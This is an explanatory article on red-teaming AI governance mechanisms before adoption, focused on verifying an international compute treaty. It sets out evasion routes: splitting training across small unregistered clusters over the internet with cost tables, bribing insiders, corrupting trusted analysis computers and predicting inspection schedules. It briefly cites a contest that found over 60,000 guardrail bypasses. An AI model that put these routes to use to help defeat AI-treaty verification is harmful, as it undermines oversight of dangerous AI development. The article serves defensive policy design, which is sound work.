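# Red-teaming AI governance mechanisms before they are adopted

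## What does it mean to red-team a governance mechanism?

A governance mechanism is a rule together with the means of checking and enforcing it, such as a speed limit with cameras and fines or an arms treaty with inspectors. In red-teaming, a group of people called the red team tries to cheat the mechanism as determined cheaters would, on paper or in practice. Ideally they do this before the mechanism comes into force, while its designers can still change it. Armies and computer-security specialists have used red teams for decades. The practice is new in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), partly because most of the mechanisms a red team might attack are still proposals.

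Suppose a group of states signs a treaty that requires each member to tell the others before it trains an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. To turn this promise into a mechanism, the members need a way to check whether the others are complying and a response for when they are not. In verification, one party, the verifier, checks whether another is following an agreed rule. The evader is the party that tries to break the rule or get around it, whether it is a real state or a player in an exercise.

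Without verification, the treaty might never exist. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players both do badly because neither can count on the other's restraint. A state that cannot detect cheating has little reason to restrain itself. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) want verification to be very likely to detect cheating, and to do so before the cheater gains any meaningful advantage.

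A red team looks for a defection route, meaning a complete sequence of steps by which a party could gain what the rule forbids without the verifier catching it in time. Under the treaty, an evader would have to get chips, house and power them, train for weeks or months, keep everyone involved quiet, and end up with a working model. Hiding the building from satellites deals with only one of those steps, and the plan still fails if customs records show where the chips went or an engineer talks in the third month. The verifier also has to find out early enough to act, since it can do little about a run it discovers a year after the evader put the model to use.

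### Computation, chips and the treaty's numbers

Training produces an AI model by adjusting numbers called parameters, sometimes hundreds of billions of them, until the model's outputs fit a very large body of data. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, according to the *Summary* of the verification problem by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. So if a state says it uses its chips only for inference, someone must check that claim.

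Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses the standard formula C = 6ND, where C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the formula implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. Lawmakers already use compute thresholds, which are amounts of computation above which a rule applies. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 regulates developers who train above 10²⁶. Computation is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and as algorithms improve, the same amount of it produces a more capable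 model.

The treaty's numbers can come from a draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in 2025, which Rahman describes as the most restrictive compute proposal in the literature. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas the treaty imagined here requires members to declare them. The draft also requires registration of any chip cluster with more computing power than 16 H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 processor. An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so 16 of them running at that rate would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. One unregistered cluster is therefore of little use to an evader. An obvious test for a red team is whether several such clusters could pool their work.

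Proposals concentrate on chips because they are the only physical one of AI's main inputs. Harack and colleagues argue that controls are easier to place on hardware than on data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the supply chain for advanced chips is also narrow, so a verifier has few places to watch. Developers normally house chips by the thousand in data centres, which have the power, cooling and fast internal links that let the chips work as one machine. Rahman thinks the largest data centres are impossible to hide because of their size and electricity use. Scher and Thiergart still recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, since a developer could spread a training run over many smaller sites. The most powerful gaming processors come close to AI chips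 in capability, so Harack and colleagues think an agreement may have to cover them or limit what they can do.

### The checks under discussion

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the verifier's task in a way that suits the treaty. The verifier has to confirm that declared training happened as described, that known data centres did nothing else, and that no hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips exist. No single check under discussion covers all of this well.

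Inspectors at a data centre could count chips, compare identifiers with the declared inventory, search for signs of tampering and read activity logs. New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty, provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. Counting chips shows how much a site could compute, not what it did compute, and Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need logs from the chips themselves to detect a forbidden run. Host states will want managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. Somebody must also be willing to request an inspection. According to a proposal from Uppsala University (2026), states have historically not used formal challenge inspections when a great power backed the violator. Under the proposal, unusual computing activity would trigger a challenge automatically.

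A chip registry records who holds which chips and where. Scher and Thiergart would build one through declarations and inspections, or by monitoring the factories, and would then track the chips with cameras or features built into the hardware. For example, a chip can respond to signals from servers in several parts of the world, and the delay in each response shows the farthest it could be from that server. The weak point is the cryptographic key inside the chip, because anyone who extracts it can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Advanced chips already in circulation lack such features, so a registry would have to track them by other means.

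Monitoring on or beside the chip is meant to reveal what the hardware is doing. On the chip, the verifier can use telemetry (the chip's readings about itself, such as power draw, temperature and memory use) or attestation (a cryptographically signed statement by the hardware about what it is or what it is running). Beside the chip, the verifier can tap network links, attach its own power sensors, or re-run a sample of the declared work on trusted machines and compare results. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent technical papers describes a device that removes hidden messages from a facility's traffic and sends a digital fingerprint of the data offsite, so auditors can test the owner's account without seeing the data. Harack and colleagues estimate that equipment beside the chip might take as little as several months of focused effort, compared with several years for new features on the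 chip.

Intelligence gathering and whistleblowing require less cooperation from the suspect. Satellite and infrared images, electricity use, customs records and large payments can point to an undeclared site. Insiders can reveal what instruments miss, and governments know how to encourage them. The US securities regulator, for example, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the sanctions that follow from their reports. Baker and colleagues say whistleblower programmes are ready to use now, but that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices the evader needs and how loyal they are.

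Several of these checks can feed into what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The verifier adds up the chip-hours a site had available, subtracts those it can explain, and checks whether the remainder would be enough for a violation. At peak speed, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours. A site with 1,000 H100s has 8.76 million chip-hours in a year, so the verifier must account for about 97 per cent of them to rule out a forbidden run. With 10,000 chips, it must account for 99.7 per cent. Real training runs below peak speed, which gives the verifier some slack, but not much at the larger site. Baker and colleagues are fairly hopeful about layers of verification that back each other up. However, they expect that evaders could get round the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress, and they list red-teaming among the remaining work.

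### Model tests, audits and wargames

In AI, "red-teaming" usually means trying to make a model do something its developer has ruled out. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, cite a competition whose participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safety guardrails of 19 AI systems. Under the treaty, a state that trains a model in secret commits a violation however well the model behaves. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that the AI field has narrowed the practice to searching for flaws in models, when its older purpose included questioning governance structures and the assumptions behind a design from its earliest conception. Red-teaming a treaty before anyone signs it is closer to that older purpose.

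A compliance auditor takes the mechanism as given and checks whether a party has kept to it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, puts numbered, tamper-evident seals on nuclear material, and its inspectors examine them during site visits for signs that someone has moved or used the material. A red team would test whether a skilled opponent could open a seal and leave it looking untouched. If so, years of clean audits prove very little, and the auditors could not have learned this from the audits.

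Policy wargames are more closely related to red-teaming, and the term "red team" comes from them. Majumdar and colleagues trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team represented the Soviet Union. Players in a wargame decide what their side would do. A wargame of the treaty might suggest that members start to cheat only once they suspect a rival of cheating, but it wouldn't show whether the inspectors would catch anyone. Red-teamers testing a mechanism assume that someone has decided to cheat and look for ways to do it. An exercise can combine the two, but evidence about motives doesn't show whether the checks work.

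### The 2024 call for exercises

Wasil and colleagues reviewed ten verification methods and listed possible ways to evade each one. Their list, in broad classes, is as follows.

| Verification method | Class of evasion |
|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Concealing the site and its heat |
| Whistleblowers | Secrecy measures, a small organisation |
| Energy monitoring | Disguising power use |
| Customs data analysis | Locally made or older chips |
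| Financial intelligence | Front companies |
| Data-centre inspections | Hidden hardware, falsified logs |
| Chip-factory inspections | Hidden production capacity |
| AI-developer inspections | Hidden code, work in an unregistered organisation |
| Chip location tracking | Altered hardware, false locations |
| Chip-based reporting | Altered firmware, distributed training |

The survey by Wasil and colleagues lists weak spots in verification methods, which falls well short of a red-team result. It gives no estimate of what each evasion would cost or how often a verifier would catch it. Each evasion it lists also targets only one method, but a violator would have to evade every method in force at once, and Wasil and colleagues expect the methods to compensate for one another's weaknesses. They describe the survey as an initial step and not a systematic one.

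The first item on their agenda for future research is red-teaming exercises for verification regimes. In their sketch, participants first play the adversary and think up ways to hide a training run or a data centre. They then switch to a blue team, the defending side, and work out which methods would catch the adversary, before returning to the adversary's side to look for ways round those methods. The exercise is inexpensive, and anyone with a draft treaty can run it in an afternoon. Its weakness is that the same people play both sides, so they are likely to miss as attackers whatever they missed as designers.

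Other researchers have asked for outsiders to do the red-teaming. Baker and colleagues suggest companies, intelligence agencies or a contest run by NIST, the US standards agency. Harack and colleagues propose bug bounties, which would reward people for finding faults in verification proposals. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out a reference design and invites readers to attack it on paper before anyone builds a version to attack in the laboratory.

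Exercises since 2024 have ranged from examining a whole treaty by argument alone to testing one check at a time on real chips. *Local detours on a narrow path*, which came out of a red-teaming sprint by Apart Research, examines how a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI would fare in China. Rahman simulated a well-resourced developer that splits a training run among clusters too small to register, and proposed a revised definition of a cluster in response. Other exercises were laboratory contests between a monitor and an evader. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether disguised training could get past a monitor that reads chip telemetry. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) covers a similar contest in which the verifier uses its own power probe.

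## How does a red team search for ways to cheat?

A red team first writes down what the rule is for and who might want to break it. It then lists the ways that evader could break the rule and estimates what each would cost, how long it would take, and how likely the verifier is to notice in time. The team attacks the mechanism by the cheapest route, the designers repair it, and the search starts again, because closing one route makes another the cheapest. The exercise that Wasil and colleagues sketched also alternates attack and defence, but it doesn't include the estimates.

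### The purpose and the evader

The treaty imagined in the previous section requires members to declare training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Its purpose might be to stop any member from building a powerful model without the others knowing. A red team that knew only the threshold would judge a run of 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP compliant, however powerful the resulting model was. Baker and colleagues treat translating a policy aim into a technical rule as a separate unsolved problem. A red team therefore has to say whether it is attacking the rule or the checks on whether members comply with it.

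In security, a threat model is a description of the attacker. For a governance mechanism, it covers who the evader is, what it can spend, what it can access, and its deadline. Someone who rents chips from a cloud provider controls only the software running on them. A company with its own data centre also controls the building, the staff and the records. A state can also use customs officers, the power grid and an intelligence service, and it can keep employees away from inspectors, so it may easily cheat in ways that a cloud customer could not.

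A red team can sometimes find a way to cheat on a small budget. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student with a laptop who, in 2020, broke an Intel security module that held a high security certification. If a check fails against an evader with so few resources, the team doesn't need to simulate a state, but a check that passes this test may still fail against one.

The threat model should also limit the number of accomplices. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers named for three prominent models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. A red team that assumes a secret project of thirty people has to explain how so few could do the work. The deadline rules out other routes, because an evader that expects a rival to finish in six months has no use for a plan that takes two years.

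### Three teams and what they know

In a full exercise, one team plays the evader and another plays the verifier. A neutral control team sets the scenario and the budgets, records what the evaders do, and settles disputes. Without this team, the evaders can dismiss an alarm as a lucky guess, and the verifiers can claim afterwards that they had been suspicious. The control team should also include cases where nobody cheats, without telling the verifiers. If every case contains a violation, a verifier can get a perfect score by always raising the alarm.

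The control team also decides how much the evader knows. In a black-box test, the evader doesn't know how the detector works, but it can try things and may see whether they set off an alarm. In a white-box test, it knows how the detector works and can design the violation around that. Black-box tests are cheaper, and they suit cases where the evader is a cloud customer who has never seen the monitoring equipment.

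For a treaty between rival states, white-box tests are more realistic. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties should agree on the design of any monitoring device, keep it simple and publish it, so that no state has to fear hidden espionage functions. A state trying to evade the treaty would then know the design, and may have helped to create it. The verifier can still keep its random choices secret, such as which chips it will examine next.

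### Listing the routes

Nuclear inspectors already search route by route, using a method called acquisition path analysis. The IAEA (2014) describes it as a structured way to find the technically plausible paths by which a state could acquire material for a nuclear weapon. Analysts break each path into steps and set an objective for detecting each step, without judging whether the state intends to take the path.

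The agency gives the example of a state with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. On one path, the state diverts uranium from the plant, makes it into targets at a secret site, irradiates the targets in the reactor to produce plutonium, and separates the plutonium at another undeclared facility. Inspectors can therefore look for missing uranium, secret target manufacture, misuse of the reactor, and secret reprocessing, and the state has to hide all four.

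The IAEA came to this method partly through a mistake. In the 1980s its staff analysed diversion paths to decide what inspectors should do at each type of facility. But the resulting criteria listed only the activities, not what each was supposed to detect, and inspectors began to focus on completing the list. Designers of an AI treaty could easily make the same mistake by fixing a number of data-centre visits without writing down which step of which route a visit should reveal.

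By the end of 2022, the IAEA had drawn up inspection plans for 133 states based on such paths, according to its *Development of a Safeguards approach*. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes software that makes the procedure more consistent. The software sets a performance target for each step and uses the targets to derive the minimum frequency and intensity of each check that inspectors must carry out.

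Listner, Canty and colleagues give a more mathematical version in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*. They draw a state's options as a network in which the points are forms of nuclear material and the links are processes that turn one form into another. Each link is diversion from a known facility, misuse of a known facility, processing at a secret one, or undeclared import. Experts score every link from 0 (very attractive) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost, and the link's weight is the average of the three scores. A computer then finds every path from start to finish and adds up the weights along each one. Listner and colleagues keep the unattractive paths too, because a state may prefer a hard path that nobody watches.

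The same kind of network would work for AI, with points such as chips, power and trained models. But an acquisition path analysis is only as complete as its network. The IAEA has a physical model of the processes relevant to making weapons material, and AI has no equally settled model. Ten years ago, few people would have included a link for training one model across many distant sites. A red team helps because its members get credit for finding links that the analysts left out.

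### Estimating the chance of detection

The time and money needed to cheat are fairly easy to estimate, since an evader buys much of the same equipment as an honest developer. The chance of detection is harder to estimate, especially for hidden sites. Listner and colleagues say that a full set of checks at a declared nuclear facility can reduce the chance of missing a diversion to 10 per cent. They offer four ways to estimate the chance of detection at undeclared facilities, but none is very satisfying.

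The simplest approach is to assume that checks for hidden sites work as well as checks at declared sites, so that a full set of checks detects 90 per cent of violations and half a set detects 45 per cent. Nobody can validate this assumption. A second approach is to use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of a violation from the available evidence. This requires a starting probability that the state is cheating, and the IAEA would have to give every state the same one to avoid discrimination. A third approach is to use historical records, but known violations are few, and those that inspectors missed may never be recorded.

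The last method divides intelligence work into five stages, from planning to reporting, and estimates the errors in each. If each stage independently has a 5 per cent chance of losing the vital clue, the process misses about 23 per cent of violations (1 − 0.95⁵). The 5 per cent is a guess, which a red team can replace for some stages with an estimate from trials, although even a run of trials with no misses leaves some uncertainty about the true rate.

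Delay also makes detection more likely. If a project has a 10 per cent chance of exposure each month, that chance rises to 47 per cent over six months and 72 per cent over a year. A slow route may therefore be a bad choice even if it costs little.

### When cheating pays

Let G be what the evader gains if it succeeds, L what it loses if the verifier catches it, and p the chance that the verifier catches it in time. On average, cheating brings (1 − p)G − pL. If honest behaviour brings zero, the evader does better to comply when

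p > G/(G + L).

With G = 3 and L = 1, the chance of detection, p, must exceed 0.75. If the signatories could raise the penalty, L, to 3, p would only have to exceed 0.5. Stronger penalties can therefore partly make up for weak detection, and vice versa, so a red team needs to assess penalties as well as detection rates.

Listner and colleagues use the same payoff for a state that cheats, but also count the harm false alarms do to honest states. If an honest state faces a false alarm with probability α, and each false alarm does it harm f, then compliance is worth −fα and the condition becomes p > (G + fα)/(G + L). If α is 0.4 and f is 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.80. So when a verifier catches more cheats only by raising more false alarms, the higher threshold offsets part of the benefit.

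The condition describes an evader that calculates using its own estimate of p. A state that overestimates its ability to avoid detection may cheat even when the system would almost certainly catch it. G is also guesswork, particularly for AI, where governments disagree about how much an advanced model is worth. The formula is best used to see how strong the checks would have to be under various assumptions.

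Most proposals rely on several checks at once. If layer i detects a violation with probability pᵢ, and the layers work independently, the chance that at least one of them detects it is

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ),

where ∏ means that the terms are multiplied together. Layers of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.79. No single layer comes near the threshold of 0.75, but together they pass it. If one insider can disable the first two, only 0.3 remains, and cheating pays handsomely.

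### Repair and repeat

The table below combines these pieces for an imaginary treaty, using only invented figures. An evader gains 3 if it succeeds and loses 1 if the verifier catches it, and it pays the cost of the route either way.

| Route | Cost | Chance of detection | Average gain to evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| False declaration at a known site | 0.2 | 0.79 | −0.36 |
| Rented chips, through front customers | 0.5 | 0.70 | −0.30 |
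| Hidden data centre | 1.0 | 0.45 | +0.20 |
| Many small unregistered clusters | 1.4 | 0.30 | +0.40 |

The small clusters cost the most money, but they leave the evader best off once the risk of capture is included, so the red team attacks them first. Suppose the designers respond with better checks that raise the chance of detection there to 0.45. The average gain from the small clusters falls to −0.20, and the evader moves to the hidden data centre. If the designers raise the chance of detection on that route to 0.55, its average gain also falls to −0.20, and the evader does best to comply.

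If the designers had spent their money on the first two routes and raised detection there to 0.95, average detection across the table would have risen from 0.56 to 0.66. This would not have affected the evader, because it was never going to take those routes. Baker and colleagues make the same point about verification in general: a rational evader attacks where detection is least likely, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part. But they note that an evader might combine small violations in several places. A red team should therefore try combinations of routes as well as single ones.

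The repaired treaty is still vulnerable to a bribed insider. The three layers in the earlier example gave a 0.79 chance of detecting a false declaration. If an insider disables two of them, that chance falls to 0.3. False declaration, which was the least attractive route in the table, then brings the evader an average gain of 1.6 before paying the insider, so the evader could afford a very large bribe.

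Red teams therefore spend a lot of effort on failures that layers share. The formula for combining layers assumes that defeating one doesn't weaken the others. In practice, two monitors may depend on the same supplier, cryptographic key or technician, and a designer who counts them as independent will overestimate the protection. A red team might find the shared technician in an afternoon with an organisation chart, whereas building a disguise that fools both monitors could take a year.

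### An evader that watches the verifier

An evader can often see where inspectors go and change its plans, but a list of routes treats the chance of detection as a fixed number. Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2018) defines an inspection game as a model in which an inspectorate with limited resources checks whether another party is following agreed rules which that party may want to break.

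In one of the earliest examples, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), Melvin Dresher of RAND worked out how a verifier should spread a limited number of inspections over a fixed period or series of events. In his game, the evader commits at most one violation and can count the inspections as they happen.

Suppose the verifier can make one visit in two months, and a visit detects only cheating that is under way at the time. The evader gains 1 if it cheats successfully and loses 1 if it is caught. If the verifier always visits in the same month, the evader can cheat in the other. The verifier's best plan is to visit in the first month with probability 1/3 and in the second with probability 2/3. An evader that cheats in the first month then succeeds two times in three and is caught one time in three, for an average gain of 1/3. Suppose it waits instead. One time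 in three, the visit has already happened and it can cheat freely in the second month. Otherwise it stays honest. Its average gain is again 1/3, so it can't do better by choosing when to cheat.

The general solution is in von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*. With n periods and m inspections left, the verifier should inspect now with probability

s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i) bᵐ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to m.

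Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n, and b is the penalty for being caught as a multiple of the gain from cheating undetected. For b = 1 and a single visit in twelve months, the chance of a visit in the first month should be 1/13, and the evader's average gain is 0.85 of the gain from cheating undetected. With six visits, the chance in the first month rises to 0.41 and the evader's average gain falls to 0.18. The average gain never reaches zero while there are fewer visits than months, because the visits might run out early. A yearly quota, like the 18 inspections under New START, lets the other side count how many visits are left.

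Von Stengel also allows for several violations of different value, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last one completes a bomb. A training run carried out in stages is similar. The verifier's best schedule does not depend on how many violations it has already missed, so it can follow the schedule without knowing that number. Von Stengel's model would be too pessimistic if chips kept trustworthy logs, because an inspection in June could then reveal a violation in March.

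In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler introduced what is now called inspector leadership. The verifier commits to the odds of an inspection and announces them, but keeps the dates random. According to von Stengel, the evader then acts legally for as long as inspections remain, and the verifier does better than it would without the commitment. A verifier can therefore publish its method without losing anything, provided nobody can predict or influence the random draw of dates. A red team testing an inspection scheme should try to predict or influence that draw. Inspectors who avoid holidays or visit convenient sites first make inspections more predictable than they realise.

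Inspection games also apply to how a verifier divides its inspectors between two states. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* finds that if each extra inspector improves detection less than the one before, the verifier should spread its inspectors over both states. If each improves detection more than the one before, as might happen when a small team can see almost nothing, the verifier should pick one state at random and send all its inspectors there.

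Listner and colleagues combine the two approaches. In their model, the state chooses among all the paths in the network or complies, and the inspectorate chooses which detection objectives to pursue. The computer looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing only its own. It can repeat the calculation for different budgets to find the smallest one at which complying is the state's best choice. The results depend on the detection probabilities, including the doubtful ones for hidden facilities. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents the subject as an extension of statistical testing. In an ordinary test, the data do not depend on the tester's plans, but an evader who knows the test will pick the violation it is least likely to detect.

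### The six layers as a target

Baker and colleagues started from a framework used by the IAEA, which makes their scheme for AI a natural one to attack in this way. The previous section gave the verifier three tasks, which concern declared work, known data centres and hidden chips. Baker and colleagues add a fourth, which is to confirm that the declared work met the rules. They then propose six layers, each of which would in principle cover all four tasks alone.

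| Layer | How it would work | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Honest chip design and manufacture |
| Network taps | Devices log a sample of the data passing between chips | Readable traffic, trusted computers for analysis |
| Analog sensors | Power and other readings, with re-runs of sampled work, account for chip use | Small margins of error, trusted computers for analysis |
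| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Staff who know and can speak |
| Interviews | Staff give violations away through inconsistent answers | Staff who know and lie badly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Sources inside the project or access to its communications |

An evader has to get past all six layers, but on only one of the four tasks. It also can't simply refuse to cooperate with inspectors, since Baker and colleagues suggest that other parties could treat a refusal as a sign of a violation.

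Hidden chips look like the most promising place for a red team to start. Against them, the layer inside the chip would rely on hardware that refuses to run unapproved work, and the two layers outside it would rely on locked server cabinets and records of each chip's movements from the factory onwards. All three have trouble with chips bought before the system existed. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that locked chips are only partly a separate safeguard, because the verifier must first find the factories, and perhaps the older clusters, by other means. An evader with a large stock of old, unrecorded chips might therefore get past all three layers at once.

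The other three layers, whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence, all depend on people. The evader can weaken all three by keeping its project small, vetting everyone and watching them closely. AI systems that write code and run experiments would help it by reducing the number of people who need to know. If each of the six layers independently had a 0.3 chance of detecting a violation, their combined chance would be 0.88. Without the three technical layers, it would fall to 0.66, and if strict secrecy made the remaining three succeed or fail together, it would fall to 0.3. Under the earlier assumptions about gain and loss, only the 0.88 chance of detection would deter the evader.

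That calculation underrates the scheme, because layers can also help each other. Baker and colleagues point out that tampering with chips takes people, any of whom might talk. One of their interviewees, who had worked in hardware manufacturing, said that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip design. Hiding a data centre can also create new witnesses. An underwater one would be hard to see from a satellite, but few companies have ever built one, so the evader might have to hire a contractor whose staff could report it. A red team that scored each layer separately would miss these effects and overestimate how easy it is to cheat.

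For a red team trying to hide undeclared work in known data centres, the obvious target is the trusted computers. Network taps and analog sensors collect different evidence, but both rely on these computers to analyse it, so an evader that could corrupt the analysis would not need to disguise its power use or network traffic. The same computers might also run the backup safety tests on declared models. Baker and colleagues propose that the two sides guard such a cluster jointly, with the verifier running the equipment inside and the inspected party controlling what information leaves.

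## Can the wording of a rule be tested for loopholes?

A red team can search the text of a rule for loopholes long before anyone builds the equipment to enforce it. The best-documented example in AI concerns *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues that supplied the numbers for the imaginary treaty. The draft would have a coalition led by the United States and China monitor every cluster above a limit of 16 H100s, or about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025.

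Such a limit needs a definition of a cluster. In the original draft, chips counted as one cluster if they were in the same place, if the links between them carried more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), or if their owner had networked them to work on a task together. The owner had to register any cluster whose combined speed exceeded 15,840 TFLOP/s (trillion operations a second), the speed of 16 H100s. The drafters chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the links between AI chips but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre, so ordinary people wouldn't break the rule by accident.

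In April 2026 a colleague of the drafters at MIRI reported that a developer might escape detection by training one model across many small sites, each below the limit, over ordinary internet lines (MIRI, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, 2026). The definition already forbade this, since the sites would be working on a task together. But inspectors who found one site would see what looked like a small, legal cluster, and its owner could deny any connection to the others.

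### Training over the internet

Chips in an ordinary training run exchange corrections to the model after every step, so they need fast links. A family of methods called DiLoCo avoids most of this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model independently for a number of steps, then sends the other sites a compressed record of what changed. The sites average the changes and continue training. Rahman says this can work in theory with less than 100 megabits per second, while data centres commonly use links of 400 gigabits per second or more.

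The drafters could not solve the problem by lowering the 25 Gbit/s limit. The average American connection downloads at 310 Mbit/s, so a limit low enough to cover DiLoCo would also cover household connections. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* uses DiLoCo as its example of an adversarial workload for much the same reason.

Rahman built a simulator to estimate what a secret run of this kind would cost. It multiplies the raw computation the chips perform by an efficiency factor, η, to find how much computation a single data centre would have needed for the same training:

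C_local = C_throughput × η

η accounts for several losses. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which causes a loss of about 9 per cent for a model with 250 billion parameters that trains for 50 steps at a time. Compression causes a loss of about 1 per cent. Averaging many copies that have learned from different data usually causes the largest loss, and at worst leaves only 15 per cent of the computation useful. If several sites have to share one copy of the model, that adds another loss.

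The simulator then corrects for the size of the model. A small site can't hold a large model in memory, so the evader has to train a small one on far more data than is efficient. Multiplying by a second factor, χ, gives the computation that a well-designed run in one data centre would need to produce an equally good model:

C_quality = C_local × χ

Rahman assumes the evader has a 100 Mbit/s connection and up to 740 days. The time limit depends on the pace of progress, because a run that takes too long is overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and software. At present rates of progress, the limit would be about four and a half months. An agreement that slowed progress would give evaders longer.

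| Target (FLOP) | Sites | Chips per site | Hardware cost | Equivalent well-designed run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (draft agreement) | 2 | 16 H100s | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ (EU AI Act) | 34 | 16 GH200s | $30.7 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | 50 A100s | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ (California's SB 53) | 4,706 | 16 H100s | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

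The last column makes the larger runs look much less attractive. An evader that spends $3.8 billion to pass 10²⁶ FLOP gets a model that a normal developer could match with about a fifth of the computation. Rahman points out that developers often prefer smaller models trained for longer, because they are cheaper to use, so the correction is too harsh for runs that only mildly exceed the optimal ratio of data to model size. But the 10²⁶ run uses 51 times that ratio.

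The larger results are also the least certain. The biggest published run of this type, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of models no larger than 16 billion parameters. The two-site run needs less than three times Covenant's computation and a model only slightly larger, so it is much closer to what developers have already done than a run across thousands of sites.

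### Does the new definition close the gap?

The repair adds memory to the definition, so a cluster now counts if it exceeds either the speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes (GB). Memory matters because it determines how large a model each site can train, and some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed.

Nvidia's A100, for example, runs at about 312 TFLOP/s and has 80 GB of memory. Under the old definition, an evader could put 50 of them in one unregistered site, for a total of 15,600 TFLOP/s and 4,000 GB, more than three times the memory of 16 H100s. Under the new definition, the site could hold only 16 A100s, which together run at less than a third of the permitted speed. Rahman calculates that the largest model an unregistered site can hold falls from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.

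In April, MIRI claimed that the change nearly doubled the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model, required five times as many sites, and closed the loophole. The full report, published in May, gives the same increase in sites but puts the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP model only roughly 50 per cent higher. That would raise the cost in the table from about $31 million to $46 million, which would hardly stop a state. Rahman also says in the report that the memory limit doesn't make evasion impossible.

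The cheapest violation in the table is unaffected, because sixteen H100s have exactly 1,280 GB of memory and the definition covers only clusters with more than that. Two such sites could still exceed the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for $1.6 million, after about 19 months at the simulated rate. MIRI argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, and that some of the technicians who visited them would talk. That may be true of an enormous run, but a two-site project needs very few technicians.

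The repair does help inspectors in another way. Under the old wording, an inspector who found 50 A100s in a warehouse had to prove that those chips were being used with others elsewhere. Under the new wording, having the unregistered chips is itself a violation, so the inspector only has to count them. An owner of 16 H100s can still deny using them with chips elsewhere.

Rahman rejected several other repairs. Capping bandwidth at 10 Mbit/s would raise the cost of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP to $2.8 billion, but the cap would be impractical to enforce. There are too many internet customers to audit, and an evader with hundreds of thousands of dollars of chips at each site can easily pay for a better connection. Monitoring traffic is also unpromising, because the sites need less than 40 Mbit/s and can disguise the pattern. Rahman recommends combining the memory limit with a chip registry, whistleblower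 programmes and surprise inspections. Article VIII of the treaty text in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tries to slow progress in distributed training by restricting research on it, but this can't withdraw methods that researchers have already published.

### Obeying the letter of the law

Rahman's evader breaks the agreement and hides the fact. A company with good lawyers may prefer avoision, conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) searches the EU AI Act for opportunities for avoision. It cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, while fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue. A firm therefore has a reason to avoid the rules and a stronger reason not to be caught breaking them.

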